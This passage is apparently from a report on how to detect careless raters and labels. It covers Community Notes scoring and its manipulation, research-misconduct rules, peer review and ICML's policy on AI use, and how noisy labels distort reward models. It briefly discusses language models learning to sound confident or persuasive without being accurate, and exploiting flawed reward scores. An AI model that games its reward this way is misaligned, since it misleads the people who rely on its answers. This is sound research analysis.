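|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note Q | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

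Note Q wins a simple vote, but the formula attributes most of its support to the first camp's viewpoint. Only P reaches 0.40, the score at which a note appears publicly. The real calculation also penalizes large values, so P would need somewhat more support than it has here. The penalty on general helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the formula attributes as much support as it can to viewpoint before crediting the note itself.

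Wojcik and colleagues tested the result on Twitter users who didn't take part in the program. In their April 2022 survey, people who saw a post with a note the formula had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw the post alone. In an earlier survey the reduction was 41%, compared with 22% for notes that had passed the 84% rule. These results are good evidence that the formula selects notes that change people's minds, but weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, since a persuasive false note could also reduce agreement.

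### How a contributor's record counts

The formula runs twice. The first run produces a provisional result for each note, and the program then checks how well each contributor's ratings match the results. A 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula as

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of ratings that count toward the score, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is how many times the contributor gave a "helpful" rating to a note that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. The second run includes only people who score at least 0.66. Someone who matched the result on 30 of 40 ratings has a score of 0.75 and stays in. A single "helpful" rating for an abusive note would cut that to 0.50, and the program would ignore all of this person's ratings.

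A rating counts toward the score only if the contributor made it before the result was known, so people can't build a record by copying old verdicts. People who write notes must meet separate requirements. In the 2022 version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the filters together removed about half of all raters.

The filter can fail if dishonest raters shift the consensus it relies on. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. The filter caught dishonest raters while they were rare. Once they became a sizable minority, they moved the consensus toward their own ratings, and the filter stopped removing them. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a real organized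 effort, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already reached "helpful" status, and lost it about a day later.

Truong and colleagues found many errors even when every simulated rater was honest. In their realistic simulations, more than 40% of helpful notes were never published. Some of these omissions were deliberate, because the designers preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones. But when the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful. In a much denser simulation, where each of 2,000 people rated every note, only 1.3% of helpful notes went unpublished. A shortage of ratings probably explains much of this gap, though the simulations also differed in other ways.

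A good record also lets people coast. Chen and colleagues analyzed a mathematical model of a site that checks comments from low-reputation users more often than those from high-reputation users. In the model, some users work hard to earn a good reputation and then exploit it, so the high-reputation group can end up performing worse. The model covers commenters, but a rater who notices that checks become rarer after a good month has the same incentive.

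### When the judges share a mistake

In the election example, suppose someone posts answer B, with its wrong number of electors, as a comment on Slashdot. It reads well, and several moderators mark it "Informative". One moderator looks up the numbers and marks it "Overrated". If only one metamoderator in five checks the facts, and the rest trust the number they remember, the chance that a majority of five metamoderators will call the careful moderator's rating "fair" is about 6%. With 25 metamoderators, it would be well under 1%. Adding metamoderators helps when each is more likely to be right than wrong. On a question that four in five get right, the same moderator would have a 94% chance with five metamoderators.

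Community Notes has the same weakness: it can exclude careful contributors who disagree with the final result and keep careless ones who agree with it. A contributor who opens the links in every note, and often finds that they don't support it, may match the final result only 60% of the time and lose all influence. Another who never opens a link but has a good sense of what people will like may match 85% of results and keep their influence. Statistical filters that remove minority opinions have the same problem, but contributors who know the Community Notes rule can also adapt to it.

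### Did contributors start to conform?

In September 2022, Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score that rose when a contributor's ratings matched a note's final status and fell when they didn't. New contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the public data from before and after the change.

The share of raters with a minority viewpoint fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the center. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority contributors also shifted away from controversial notes, by about 7.5 percentage points more than other contributors did.

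Alimohammadi and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which people compromise between their own opinion and the result they expect:

rating given = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected result

If a rater would honestly give a note 0.9, expects a result of 0.3, and weighs the two equally (ρ = 0.5), they report 0.6. The model assumes that ρ is lower on controversial notes, so the ratings contain less independent judgment where the program most needs it.

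The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. The link between viewpoint and ratings would also weaken if contributors had learned to judge notes on their merits, which is the program's goal. The move away from controversial notes is harder to explain that way, although Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons of topics don't identify the cause.

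### Two other ways to use a record

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable. Their method fits the usual formula, measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and then fits it again with more weight on people whose ratings were closer. A contributor who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps full influence as long as their viewpoint explains the disagreement. On a year of real ratings, the method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%.

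The problem with predictability is that someone who always votes for their own side is very predictable. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point this out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, and instead multiply the note's helpfulness by a number for each rater, called quality sensitivity. It measures how closely a person's ratings follow the note's estimated quality after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. A partisan who ignores quality gets a number near zero, and so has almost no influence on the result.

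Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy. They had no independent record of which notes were good, so they measured accuracy by closeness to the estimate that a much larger number of ratings would give, which could itself be wrong.

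The table shows how each approach would be likely to treat different contributors:

| Contributor | Agreement with the final result | Predictability | Quality sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks sources and usually agrees with others | High | High | High |
| Checks sources and has a minority viewpoint | Often lower | High | High |
| Often catches errors that both camps miss | Low | Low | Low |
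| Votes for their own side without reading | Varies | High | Near zero |
| Guesses what most people will say | High | High | High |
| Clicks at random | Low | Low | Near zero |

The newer methods treat political minorities better, and quality sensitivity also deals with blind partisans. Neither method helps a person who is right when almost everyone else is wrong, or catches a person who is good at guessing the majority view. A better formula can't fix this, because all three methods use the ratings as their standard. To fix it, someone would have to check a sample of notes against the sources.

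### Training language models on community feedback

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose letting language models write notes while people continue to do all the rating. The team includes members of X's Community Notes staff. They also suggest using the ratings to train the models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

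The reward model would learn to predict how different kinds of contributors would rate a note, instead of learning from choices between two answers. The developer would put those predicted ratings into the Community Notes formula to calculate the note's general helpfulness, i_n, and use that as the reward. A note that one camp liked and the other disliked would therefore get a low reward. The paper is a proposal and reports no training results.

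Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or adopt a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest countering the blandness by also rewarding notes that try something new, and the inaccuracy by giving raters AI tools that check sources or argue for and against a note.

The formula itself doesn't protect against careless assertion, because it removes only the preferences that divide the camps. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.1 to everyone's rating of a note. Both camps share the increase, so the viewpoint term can't explain it, and all of it goes into i_n. A note that deserved 0.35 now scores 0.45 and appears publicly. If the developer uses i_n as a reward, the model learns to sound confident.

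R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* evaluates seven months of AI-written notes on X. AI notes required 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for human notes. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sourcing and neutral tone, and most often criticized them as unnecessary. Raters can judge directness and tone without opening a link, so the result is encouraging about efficiency but doesn't show whether the notes are more accurate.

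*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also calls its method reinforcement learning from community feedback, but it uses the name more loosely, taking its preferences from how often scientists cite papers. No rater compares the two papers in a pair, so there are no individual judgments to check for carelessness.

### What a preference dataset would have to store

Some features of these systems would help a developer tell honest errors from careless judgments, but the usual preference record has no room for them:

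| Feature | What the dataset would need |
|---|---|
| A record for each rater | A stable anonymous ID, with the time and instructions for every label |
| Visible reasons | The reason the rater gave, saved before the rater saw anyone else's choice |
| Independent judges | Each person's separate label, and what that person could see when choosing |
| Agreement across camps | Several labels per pair, from raters who also share other pairs |
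| A second chance for dissenters | The labels of excluded raters, and why the developer excluded them |

A stated reason gives the metamoderator something to check. If the moderator who marked down answer B could add "there are 538 electors, not 270", a metamoderator could confirm it in seconds. Slashdot's moderators could not give such a reason because they had to choose from a fixed list, where "Overrated" could equally reflect a factual correction or a grudge.

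Slashdot's metamoderators saw the original decision before giving their verdict, and the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues with AI suggestions shows how strongly seeing an answer can sway people toward it. To get independent judgments, a developer would need to change this procedure, and could have the second rater choose between the two answers before revealing the first rater's choice and reason.

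Agreement across camps is the most expensive feature because many people must judge the same items. In the Goyal data, the average note had more than 120 ratings. A company that can afford 10,000 labels could get one label each for 10,000 pairs or five each for 2,000, and even five is few for estimating viewpoints. Labels from ordinary chatbot users don't overlap. A second layer of verdicts also costs money. At Slashdot's rate of about five verdicts per decision, reviewing all 10,000 labels would take more than 50,000 verdicts, while reviewing a random tenth would take about 5,000.

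The dataset should also record separate answers to two questions that Slashdot's "fair" button combined: "Would you have made the same choice?" and "Could a careful person have made it?" If the second rater answers no to the first and yes to the second, the original label may be an honest error or a legitimate disagreement, and the written reason may show which. If both answers are no, the developer has reason to check the original rater's other work.

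## How peer review and research misconduct rules judge care and intent

When someone accuses a researcher of faking data, the university has to decide whether a careful person could have made the same mistake. An image that appears twice under different labels could be a filing error or fraud, and the published figure looks the same either way. Scientific conferences have a milder version of this problem with peer reviewers, who judge whether other researchers' papers deserve publication. Under the US misconduct rules, universities try to establish what the accused person knew. Conferences have more often rated the reviews themselves, though in 2026 one punished hundreds of reviewers for breaking a rule they had agreed to follow.

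### What counts as misconduct

The US regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, covers biomedical and behavioral research that the Public Health Service supports, including work under grants from the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in 2024, and institutions must follow the new version for allegations they receive on or after January 1, 2026. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reporting or reviewing research. Misconduct "does not include honest error or differences of opinion".

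HHS had also proposed defining honest error as "a mistake made in good faith" (Federal Register, 2023), because some institutions had complained that the lack of a definition led to inconsistent decisions. Most people who commented on the definition thought it unnecessary, and HHS dropped it. The final rule therefore doesn't specify how much effort someone must have made to avoid a mistake for it to count as honest, which matters because a sincere person can still be careless.

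A finding of misconduct has three requirements. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, the allegation must be more likely true than not, and the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Part 93 doesn't apply to commercial data labeling, but its definitions of those three words translate fairly easily:

| Term | Definition | A comparable rater |
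|---|---|---|
| Intentionally | "with the aim of carrying out the act" | Picks the worse answer on purpose |
| Knowingly | "with awareness of the act" | Submits a chatbot's pick, aware that it isn't their own judgment |
| Recklessly | "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism" | Clicks without reading, knows the labels may be meaningless, and doesn't care |

The 2005 version of the regulation used these words without defining them. The 2023 proposal defined acting recklessly as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk for harm". Commenters asked what "harm" meant and how recklessness differed from knowledge, and several wanted examples distinguishing "careless" from "reckless" supervision. HHS says it changed the wording to make it easier to apply to research. The new definition covers only research activities and only the risk of fabrication,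 falsification or plagiarism.

The change also seems to move ordinary carelessness further from misconduct, although HHS doesn't give that as a reason. A committee can judge "proper caution" by comparing a person's conduct with what other scientists do, whereas "indifference" is an attitude. Suppose the head of a laboratory doesn't check students' data often enough. Under the proposed wording, a committee might have called this reckless if it showed that the person knew of some risk. It now has to show that the person knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and was indifferent to it. Institutions can still deal with sloppy work under their own standards.

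Within Part 93, the rule for accusers comes closest to the idea of careless assertion. Accusers act in good faith only if they reasonably believe the allegation, given what they know at the time, and don't recklessly disregard information that would disprove it. An accusation made without any reasonable basis therefore isn't in good faith, even if it turns out to be true.

### Who has to prove what

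The institution or HHS must prove misconduct, including the researcher's state of mind. Researchers must prove any affirmative defenses or mitigating factors they raise. Whoever decides the case must give "due consideration" to credible evidence of honest error that the researcher presents. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained these requirements in August 2026.

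The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the HHS office that oversees research misconduct cases, explains in its *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) that an institution doesn't have to disprove honest error if there is no evidence of it, but must consider any evidence there is, whoever supplied it.

Under research misconduct rules, researchers create evidence against themselves if they deliberately destroy the relevant records after learning of an accusation, or if they claim to have the records but refuse to hand them over. In data labeling, the company usually holds the records. If it has kept only the labels, a careful rater has no record to show that they took care.

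ORI's guidance also suggests what to look for. Most of its suggestions have a counterpart in rating work:

| Question about a researcher | Question about a rater |
|---|---|
| Is this a single occurrence or part of a pattern? | Do the rater's other labels show the same problem? |
| Did most of the errors make the data fit the hypothesis? | Did most of the errors save time or favor one model? |
| Could other researchers easily have made this error? | Do trusted raters miss the same thing in this pair? |
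| Did the researcher take reasonable steps to correct the data? | Did the rater go back and fix or flag earlier labels? |
| Does the researcher explain how the error happened? | Can the rater explain the choice? |

The rater who preferred the confident answer that gave 270 as the total number of presidential electors may have made an honest error or been careless. If the company shows the pair to five trusted raters and three of them also miss the error, the mistake was easy to make, so honest error becomes more plausible. Carelessness is more plausible if the rater chose the more confident answer in almost every pair and took four seconds each time.

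None of these questions is decisive alone. A pattern of errors can come from a sincere misunderstanding, because a rater who misreads the instructions will repeat the mistake in every label. Explanations are also weak evidence, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed.

The timing of these decisions favors the accused, because clearing someone takes less work than finding against them. An institution begins with an inquiry, which should take no more than 90 days, and moves to an investigation only if the allegation may have substance. It can accept honest error and close the case at the inquiry stage, but it can't find misconduct or decide that someone acted recklessly until it has investigated. The 2023 proposal would have made institutions wait for the investigation before accepting honest error, but HHS dropped the idea after commenters objected that it would burden everyone involved.

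Finding a researcher guilty of misconduct is very expensive. HHS estimates that the reporting and record-keeping requirements take an institution about 961 hours per case, including 300 hours for recording and transcribing interviews. That costs about $106,000 per case, or $24.5 million a year for 230 cases. The cost of one case would buy about 213,000 preference labels at 50 cents each.

Few cases end in a federal finding. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) received 446 allegations in 2025, according to its *2025 ORI Annual Report* (2026). It closed 127 cases that year, some of which had begun earlier. It found misconduct in two, made no finding in 43, and declined to pursue the other 82. It also closed 50 matters administratively. These numbers don't show that misconduct is rare or that the other researchers made honest errors. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported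 Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* notes that ORI has blamed past low totals on staffing problems, among other things. An institution's own finding also stands even if ORI makes none.

The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) confirms that institutions must determine the accused person's state of mind, even if skipping this step would save money, because the regulation requires it for a finding of misconduct.

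### Rating the reviews

Part 93 covers peer reviewers who steal ideas from the papers they review, but not those who skim a paper and write three vague sentences. To catch careless reviews, a conference could ask other people to rate them. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested how well this works at NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest AI conferences.

They recruited 7,740 evaluators, who completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. Of the evaluators, 3,429 were authors of the papers under review, 2,395 were reviewers of the same papers, 493 were meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers, and 1,423 were outsiders with relevant expertise. They gave each review an overall score on a 7-point scale, whereas Slashdot's metamoderators could only choose between "fair" and "unfair". They also rated each review's understanding of the paper,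 coverage, supporting evidence and constructiveness on 5-point scales.

Researchers ran a randomized trial to see whether evaluators would mistake length for quality. They made longer versions of ten reviews without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions as sentences. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 outside evaluators to see either a short or a long version.

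The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average, and the originals scored 3.73. If one evaluator saw the short version of a review and another saw the long one, the long version had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, counting ties as half. Ratings for coverage rose the most, by 0.83 points on the 5-point scale. Ratings for how well the review supported its claims rose by 0.31, although the researchers had added no support. Experience may have reduced the effect a little, since it was 0.39 points among meta-reviewers and 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but with only 124 meta-reviewers, the difference could be chance.

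Authors had a different bias, against reviews that recommended rejection. Goldberg and colleagues compared how the same author rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They used only pairs of similar length that other people had rated within a point of each other. In these 418 pairs, authors scored the rejecting review 1.4 points lower on average. The authors had nothing to gain from this, since their scores affected neither the reviewers nor the papers. Because other people rated the reviews similarly, most of the gap probably reflects the verdict.

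When two evaluators ranked the same two reviews, they also often disagreed, putting them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion. These figures exclude ties, and random scores would have produced 50% disagreement. If every pair had a correct order and evaluators made independent mistakes, a disagreement rate of 30% would mean that each evaluator was right about 82% of the time. Peer reviews of papers at NeurIPS 2016 were only slightly more consistent, with 25% to 30% disagreement by the same measure.

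Goldberg and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the variation in scores among the quality of the review, the evaluator's general harshness or generosity, and everything else. For evaluators other than authors, quality accounts for an estimated third or so of the variation in a single score. Averaging the scores of five evaluators would raise that share to about 72%. But "quality" in this model means whatever evaluators tend to agree on, and they tend to agree that longer reviews are better. The half-point gain from padding equals about three quarters of the standard deviation in estimated quality, and averaging more scores would not remove it.

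The study may overstate the problem in some respects. The evaluators were volunteers who knew that their scores had no consequences, and they might have read more closely if a colleague's reputation had depended on it. Those in the length trial hadn't reviewed the papers themselves, so they were less able to recognize filler. But the evaluators also had no reason to cheat, so the researchers couldn't study dishonest evaluations, which might become common if the scores affected promotions.

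Ratings of reviews do carry some information. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reviewers received a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Editors gave somewhat higher ratings to the reviews that found more of them. Another study found that accepted articles with longer reviews later received more citations. Length may well accompany effort when nobody is grading it, but reviewers who know that someone is grading length can add 500 words with almost no effort, especially with a chatbot.

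The same is true of the written reasons a company might ask raters to give. A supervisor will probably suspect carelessness more readily on reading "B is clearer" than on reading three fluent sentences from a rater who described both answers without checking anything in them. Counting the flaws a reviewer finds in a test manuscript is a sounder measure of a review, and the equivalent for raters is a known-answer item.

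### Punishing a broken agreement

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) avoided judging quality when it enforced its 2026 rules on AI use. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe two policies. Policy A banned language models in reviewing, while Policy B allowed limited use, such as to understand papers and polish reviews. The organizers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

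The organizers then marked the submitted papers so that if a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and copied its output, the review would probably contain a recognizable trace. They didn't use general AI-text detectors, and a person checked every flagged review. They identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A.

The penalties increased with the number of violations and the reviewer's role:

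- The organizers deleted every flagged review.
- If the reviewer was the one whom a paper's authors had designated to review in return for submitting it, they rejected that paper. This led to 497 rejections, about 2% of submissions, involving 398 reviewers.
- If more than half of a person's reviews were flagged, they deleted all of them and removed the person from the reviewer pool. This happened to 51 people.

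The organizers estimated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review. This standard is much stricter than wrongly flagging about one in every 10,000 honest reviews, and far stricter than the 5% rate of false accusations in the survey checks described earlier.

The 1% figure counts only the violations the organizers detected. They acknowledge that the method was easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless uses, so 1% is a minimum. The rate among Policy A reviews must be higher than 1%, because the figure is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B.

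Agarwal and colleagues claim only that each flagged reviewer used a language model at some point after agreeing not to. They also state that they are not judging how good the reviews were or what the reviewers intended. A Policy A reviewer who spent a day on a paper and asked a chatbot to explain a difficult proof broke the rule, while a Policy B reviewer who did the same didn't. A Policy A reviewer who skimmed the abstract and wrote four dismissive sentences without using a language model complied.

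The rule therefore measures care only indirectly. The organizers could enforce it with confidence because they judged conduct, which is easier to assess than effort. But rejecting a paper also punishes any co-authors who had no part in the review, and the conference had to find new reviewers for papers that lost theirs.

### Judging the claims in a review

For its 2026 edition, ICLR, another large AI conference, responded differently to complaints about AI-written reviews. It let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for whatever they posted. Its organizers used AI-text detectors only to choose which reviews to examine, and relied on the researchers supervising the process to identify the bad ones. Reviewers broke the rules by posting a very poor review with false claims, misrepresentations or invented references, whether or not a chatbot had written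 it. Penalties could include rejection of the reviewer's own papers.

ICLR's approach comes closer to judging careless assertion, because it is based on what the reviewer claimed. A reviewer who criticizes a paper for ignoring a nonexistent study has made a claim that a quick search would have disproved. One such mistake could be a misremembered title, but a reviewer who made a reasonable effort to check would be unlikely to make five.

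ICLR also asked authors to report these reviews, with evidence of specific errors rather than an overall score. Authors tend to judge reviews that reject their work harshly, but even an angry author can identify an invented reference, and the supervisor can confirm it independently. The approach works less well for vague reviews, because "the experiments are unconvincing" is hard to prove false. Reviewers who want to avoid punishment could make fewer checkable claims.

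Some conferences go further and punish neglect in general. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML may reject every paper co-authored by a reviewer who neglects their duties, regardless of merit. Neglect includes missing deadlines without making arrangements, failing to communicate, breaking the AI policy and submitting low-quality reviews. ICML also records the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals. It is harder to establish that a review is low-quality than that a deadline was missed, and a conference that enforces the rule on review quality faces all the problems that Goldberg and colleagues found.

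Another conference, CVPR, rejected 19 papers in 2025 because meta-reviewers had flagged some of their authors as "highly irresponsible" reviewers. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, cite this as a precedent for holding reviewers accountable. They argue that reviewers neglect their work partly because authors bear all the consequences of a bad review, and partly because of heavy workloads and a lack of rewards.

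Kim and colleagues propose that authors rate each review in two stages. Authors would first see only the review's summary of the paper, its list of strengths and its questions, and would rate how well the reviewer understood the paper. They would see the weaknesses and the score only afterwards. This is a sensible response to the bias against rejecting reviews, although authors may still guess the verdict from the tone. Kim and colleagues also suggest a length limit, because reviewers might write long lists of strengths to please authors. The padding experiment supports this limit too, but they haven't tested the proposal.

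The two-stage idea would also work well for checking raters. A supervisor could first read a rater's reason with the choice removed and judge whether the rater had understood both answers, then see which one the rater preferred.

### Which approach could work for a 50-cent label?

A peer review takes hours and leaves pages of text. A preference label takes a few minutes and leaves a click, so the three approaches have very different costs:

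| Approach | What it costs | Whom it treats wrongly | Best use in rating work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the person's state of mind | About 961 hours per federal misconduct case | Lets many careless people go | Before dismissing a rater or deleting thousands of labels |
| Rate the work | Several evaluators per item | Rewards padding and agreeable verdicts | Small samples of written reasons |
| Punish a broken rule | Cheap per item once the system can record violations | Punishes careful rule-breakers and misses careless people who comply | Every label |

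A shorter version of ORI's process could be worthwhile for a rater's whole record, though the state of mind behind a single label is never worth investigating. Suppose a rater has produced 5,000 labels at 50 cents each, for a total of $2,500. A two-hour review by a supervisor paid $30 an hour would cost $60. In that time, the supervisor could compare the rater's errors with those of trusted raters, check whether the errors became more common late in sessions, and ask the rater about a few choices. As under Part 93, the supervisor could clear the rater quickly but would need more evidence to find against them.

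A company would also need a higher standard of proof than Part 93, which requires only that misconduct be more likely than not. Investigators apply that standard to a small number of cases after extensive fact-finding. A company can't safely apply it to statistical scores for thousands of raters. The five-second label discussed earlier, with a 53% chance of being careless, would just meet the standard. If the company acted on 1,000 labels like it, about 470 of the accusations would be wrong.

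Having evaluators check every label is too expensive. If an evaluator earning $20 an hour takes five minutes to check a label, the check costs about $1.67, more than three times the price of the label. Using five evaluators would cost over $8. There is also little to evaluate unless the company asks for a written reason, and then the rater has a motive to pad it.

Procedural rules are the most practical option for routine work if the company chooses steps that careful people would take anyway and that software can record. For example, it could require raters to scroll through both answers and open at least one source when an answer cites any. A rater who chooses in four seconds without scrolling has broken the rule, and the company doesn't need to determine why. A ban on chatbots is harder to enforce because ICML's method relied on the text that reviewers submitted, and a rater submits a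 label with only a click.

Even good rules add work for careful people. If opening a source adds 20 seconds to each of 10,000 labels, that is about 56 extra hours, or $1,100 at $20 an hour. If the company doesn't pay for this time, raters will have a reason to open the link without reading the source, and the log will look the same either way. Even a rater who reads the source and sees that it contradicts the confident answer can still prefer that answer for its style. To prevent this, the instructions would have to specify how much an unsupported claim should count against an answer.

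ICML's graduated penalties would suit rating work better than its harshest penalty. The company could drop a label whenever the log shows a broken rule, without accusing the rater of anything, and review the rater's record only if violations affect a large share of their work. If many raters on a project break the same rule, the company should check whether they had enough time to follow it.

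## What careless labels do to a reward model

No check catches every careless rater, so some careless labels will end up in the training data. How much harm they do depends less on their number than on whether they favor one kind of answer.

### The same number of bad labels, two different results

Suppose we have a large set of comparisons like the one about US elections. Each pairs a careful answer that hedges where it should with a more confident answer that contains a mistake. Attentive raters choose the careful answer 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that rate into a score gap by taking the logarithm of the odds, which gives ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favor of the careful answer.

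Now suppose attentive raters supply only half of the labels:

| Source of the other half | Careful answer chosen | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive raters, as before | 80% | 1.39 |
| Raters who flip a coin | 65% | 0.62 |
| Raters who always pick the more confident answer | 40% | −0.41 |
| Diligent raters who share a misconception | 40% | −0.41 |

Raters who choose at random shrink the gap between the two answers' scores, but the careful answer still scores higher. Raters who habitually pick the confident answer cause the reward model to score the mistaken answer higher. Diligent raters can have the same effect if they all remember the number 270 and choose the answer that misuses it. Even a perfect test of effort would leave their labels in the dataset.

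Suppose attentive raters prefer the careful answer to the confident one 80% of the time. If a share c of the labels are coin flips, the careful answer wins 0.8 − 0.3c of the time, which stays above 50% until no attentive raters are left. If the same share always picks the confident answer, the careful answer wins 0.8(1 − c) of the time, and the confident answer ranks higher once c passes 37.5%. More data helps only in the first case. When half the labels are coin flips, the careful answer wins 65% of the time, and establishing that preference takes about six times as many labels as establishing an 80% preference, but a developer can buy them. Once the order is reversed, extra labels only strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer.

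A reward model is usually trained on many pairs, with one label for each, and learns what similar pairs have in common. The 40% therefore describes a type of comparison. Annotators who habitually label by a visible feature, such as a confident tone, give the model a simple pattern to learn.

In the standard theory, training the language model on these scores multiplies its odds of giving one answer over the other by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 1, the odds of the careful answer rise fourfold with attentive raters and 1.9-fold with coin flips, but fall by a third with the habit. Halving β raises the coin-flip figure to 3.4, which makes up for most of the noise, but a weaker penalty also makes it easier for the language model to exploit flaws in the scores. With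 the habit, halving β makes the careful answer even less likely.

### Experiments that swap labels at random

Researchers usually study noisy labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. A coin flip gives the wrong label half the time, so swapping 25% of labels has the same average effect as replacing half of all labels with coin flips.

In a reassuring early result, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets and found that accuracy hardly changed until they had swapped 30% to 40% of the labels. The models' predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 but mostly stayed above 0.5 for the correct answer. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay the same while the gap between the scores shrinks.

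Some models were more sensitive. With 30% of labels swapped, they kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their original accuracy, and the lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. If that model started at 70% accuracy, it ended at about 55% and lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which gives 50%.

Wu measured the score gap and accuracy of two reward models using HH-RLHF. The average gap halved at 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy was a poor indicator of this damage, since swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points.

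To see how this affects the answers people would receive, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The benefit over choosing at random shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. Any scoring rule would do that, even a useless one, so a rising score isn't evidence that the answers are improving.

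More recent experiments also show a gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with arbitrary ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with agreed answers. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of labels arbitrary, 75.7% with half, and 53.2% with all. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, and the results followed the same mathematical trend as without noise, though slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons, which fits the idea that random errors average out.

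### How real carelessness differs

Swapping labels at random is a good way to simulate raters who choose at random. It also simulates raters who always click on the left, provided the interface shuffles the answers. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a training method for noisy preferences, calls random, symmetric errors the standard assumption. It argues that errors favoring one label are equivalent to symmetric ones, because exchanging the two answers also exchanges the labels. This argument doesn't cover habits that depend on what the answers contain, such as always picking the longer one.

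Systematic errors aren't always harmful, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested ratings that were consistently shifted along the scale, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. A preference for length or confidence affects which answers the reward model favors, but a consistent shift may have little effect on this.

Real errors also cluster on difficult pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used the Bradley-Terry formula to generate errors, so close pairs received more of them, and the trend still held. But Wu found that swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The two results are compatible because the formula makes labels on close pairs nearly random, while Wu made every one of them wrong. An unsure rater's errors resemble the first case,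 and a misconception that many raters share resembles the second.

Even random errors may push a reward model toward a shortcut. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, which made the labels pure noise. *PaTaRM* (2025), however, reports that its reward model, which judges answers against written criteria, reached a higher peak with 10% to 20% of labels swapped than with none. The paper attributes this to a little noise disrupting superficial patterns. A standard Bradley-Terry model in the same study still fell to chance with 50% of labels swapped.

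### Corrections and their assumptions

**Label smoothing** treats every label as slightly uncertain. If L is the penalty for a label, the smoothed penalty is (1 − α) × L(label) + α × L(flipped label). With α = 0.1, the target probability for each label is 90% instead of 100%, which limits the gap between the two answers' scores to about 2.2. This stops a single wrong label from producing an extreme score, but it can't change which answer scores higher.

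A **corrected loss** goes further and tries to undo the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO, and the same algebra works for a reward model. If a share e of the labels are flipped, then

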